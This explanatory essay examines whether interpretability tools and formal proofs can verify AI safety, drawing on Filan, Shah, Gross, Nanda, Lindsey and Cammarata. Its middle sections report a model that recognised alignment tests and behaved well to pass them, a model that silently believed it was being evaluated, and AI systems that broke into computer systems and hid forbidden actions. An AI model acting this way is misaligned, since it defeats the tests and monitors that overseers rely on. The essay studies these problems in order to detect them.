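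The plan assumed that good results in training wouldn't be enough to show that a system is safe. Filan imagined developers training a system in simulations, but some situations are too hard to simulate well. His examples include those the CEO of Amazon might face, and the appearance of the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor in 2020. Developers couldn't include those factors in a simulation, so a system might behave well until it saw them and then act differently.

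Filan also required that neither the inspection tools nor the method for reading their results be a machine-learning system, unless developers had already "made transparent and verified" that system too. Otherwise, they would be relying on a network they didn't understand to decide whether to trust another.

Developers would also need to know what to look for. Under one proposed definition, an agent is a system that people can usefully predict only by assuming that it pursues a goal nearly optimally. Filan rejected this definition because it depends on who is predicting and can't be applied until the system is running. He wanted definitions based on facts available before the system runs, and admitted that "optimisation" and "belief" still lacked them. In his 2019 post, he wrote that transparency had the advantage of not requiring users to choose a proposition in advance. A safety filter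 loses much of that advantage because its users have a particular question to answer.

A reader asked whether such a filter could catch every unsafe system. Filan imagined tools that would output "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and said the question was how often they would have to output "don't know".

### What would it cost to understand a network?

Shah thought the research was useful but doubted that it would prevent a catastrophe in the way Filan described. His main objection was cost. He suggested that even if a network divided neatly into parts, one that people understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't. Filan agreed that this would be somewhat too expensive. But he thought the figure was too high if it came from OpenAI's work on image networks, because researchers had learned from that work what to look for.

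Shah replied that he had made the number up, and that an estimate from existing work would be far higher. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. People had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah suggested that including the researchers' time in the training cost might halve this ratio, including the cost of trying different training settings might halve it again, and including the cost of collecting data might divide it by ten. Together, these changes would still leave a ratio of 1,250 to 1.

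The ratio gets worse as networks grow only if the cost of understanding them rises faster than the cost of training them. Filan guessed that the cost of training rises faster than the size of the network. A rough estimate in the same exchange, based on published results for language models, made the cost of training proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the power of 1.6. A network ten times as large would then cost about 40 times as much to train, so people could spend about 40 times as much on understanding it without making the ratio worse. Shah still expected understanding to become disproportionately harder, because he doubted that people could easily pick out a network's parts.

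Shah also compared an explanation of a network to ordinary code, which can contain bugs even though programmers understand it. Filan proposed retraining each part of the network until it fitted the explanation better, and hoped that the remaining errors would reduce performance rather than cause a disaster. Shah suspected that this wouldn't work very well, since there may be no simple description that leaves nothing out.

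### How well do people understand large models now?

The largest teams have moved away from full understanding as a near-term goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted from complete reverse-engineering to problems where partial understanding could help with safety. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though they couldn't rule it out. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

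One of their examples shows how partial understanding of a model can help. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. This is a version of Filan's filter, since the inspection took place before deployment and uncovered a problem that testing had missed. But subtracting the pattern only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% isn't an upper limit on the rate of misaligned behaviour.

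Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring only their written reasoning may miss more. Another is the need to find out why AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

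Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is much more optimistic. He worked on the early studies of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which had neurons that responded to both cats and cars. Those neurons helped convince many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls this a misreading. He trained an improved version of the network with the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

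He thinks that many apparently mixed neurons first responded to one idea and then came to respond to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", in which the letters "i" and "y" are not adjacent. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of neuron responses serve one main function and another 7% serve two related functions, leaving 2–4% unexplained. An automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

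If these figures are right, Shah's estimate of the cost is probably much too high for this part of the work. But Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include. A list of what neurons respond to also doesn't explain what they do together. And in a model with a million neurons, 2% would be 20,000 neurons, which could easily contain a fault.

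*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that a related Goodfire study removed the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a model and increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Removing that activity makes the network much easier to study, but it helps less with proofs, because small effects that hardly matter on average can still combine badly on a rare input, as they did in the work on compact proofs. The writer also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether these techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

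### Can one network explain another?

Some of the most useful new tools do not meet Filan's condition at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. The method starts with two copies of the model. One learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

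The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help the second copy without being accurate if the two copies used words with private meanings. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

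By Filan's standard, developers would first have to understand and verify both copies, each about as complicated as the model they wanted to inspect. Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, though Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems a reasonable way to treat tools that often work but that nobody fully understands.

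A compact proof can use a trained tool, such as a crosscoder, without assuming the tool is accurate. The proof includes a bound on the crosscoder's errors, so a bad description of the model weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false.

### Which property would anyone prove?

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier needs a specification. Filan raised this problem in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 episode of his podcast. He had hoped that compact proofs would help establish the safety of very large models, but he said that it's hard to prove anything about something so big and that it isn't obvious what to prove.

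Gross considered the second difficulty much less serious. He suggested starting with a weak stand-in for safety, such as "another large model looks at the output and says it is safe". This is not an acceptable definition of safety, but a short enough proof that a model meets it would show which parts of the model matter most for producing outputs that look safe. Gross hoped that these would also be the parts that matter for real safety. He acknowledged that this assumes a short explanation of one property will tend to carry over to others.

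Filan isn't convinced that the two approaches can show this. He considers two problems in AI safety especially hard: a model may produce things that look good but aren't, and it may do something catastrophic on a rare input that testers never find. A proof that a model predicts its training data well doesn't obviously help with either problem.

Gross proposed addressing rare inputs by covering far more than the training data. One might prove something about every possible sequence of text up to a certain length, with another model judging whether each output contains, say, instructions for making a bomb. He also hoped that people could read the proof to learn whether outputs look good because they are good or for some other reason.

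The number of possible inputs is a problem for the proposal for rare inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten fragments, nearly all of them gibberish. A proof that the model is safe on 99.9999% of them would leave 10⁴¹ exceptions, which could include every sensible request of that length that anyone will ever type. Gross said elsewhere in the interview that his kind of proof can give some inputs more weight, or show that no bad input exists, but that the bounds might then be much worse.

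Filan gives a good example of how much a proof of a modest property can rule out if it allows no exceptions. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". The proof also rules out any fault that would let an attacker run a program of their choice through the browser, because the attacker could choose one that prints a document. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't rule out such a fault.

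But the more a short proof would establish, the less likely it seems that anyone will find one. Filan said this was making him more pessimistic, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted. Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about large models as companies deploy them, except perhaps proofs that amount to running the model on nearly every input and skipping a few near-duplicates. He is more hopeful about cases where the stakes are so high that developers would accept the drawbacks of changing the model to make proofs about it easier.

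### Proving things about what the AI writes

Gross thinks it makes more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI. Developers who need a guarantee could have a general model write a small program for the job, then prove that the program is correct without having to understand the model. He had helped verify human-written code in this way, on a team that worked on encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

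This only works if a program small enough to verify can do the job. Filan gave the example of aviation, which still relies on pilots and air traffic controllers. He supposed this was because they do better than any program people could verify. Gross replied that future systems might write both the program and the proof for such tasks. For systems too messy for that, he would have an AI study the original and write a new version from scratch that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

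A research programme called "guaranteed safe AI" aims for proofs of safe behaviour in the world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system keeps to the specification within that model. The attraction is that safety no longer depends on anyone's ability to read the AI's mind. If a simple, trusted program can check the proof, it doesn't matter how strange or untrustworthy the system that found it was. (Filan found it unclear whether advocates wanted proofs about the AI itself or about its outputs.)

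Verification's weak point is its model of the world. It would be fairly simple to prove that the software in an insulin pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour. A proof that it never harms a patient would require a mathematical description of how each patient's body responds to insulin, food and exercise, and would be only as reliable as that description. Filan's 2020 post gives a reason to expect such descriptions to be hard to write for general-purpose AI. If developers can't simulate everything the CEO of Amazon might face, they probably can't write it down as formal assumptions either. Verification looks most promising for narrow jobs involving physics or software that engineers already know how to describe.

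AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to find. Gross noted in 2025 that verifying a program usually takes 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code. The Linux operating system has about 30 million lines of code, so verifying it would take at least 300 million lines of proof, far too many for people to write. He thought the best models could already do most of the reasoning, and that the remaining obstacles were mainly engineering problems, including slow proof-checking software. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of new research results. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models can do, reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible on a much larger scale.

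A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the right one to prove. A mathematician working on a famous conjecture can look up its exact statement, but nobody has written down what it would mean for a general-purpose AI to be safe. An AI could draft that specification too, but someone would still have to judge whether it captured what they wanted, which can't be settled by proof.
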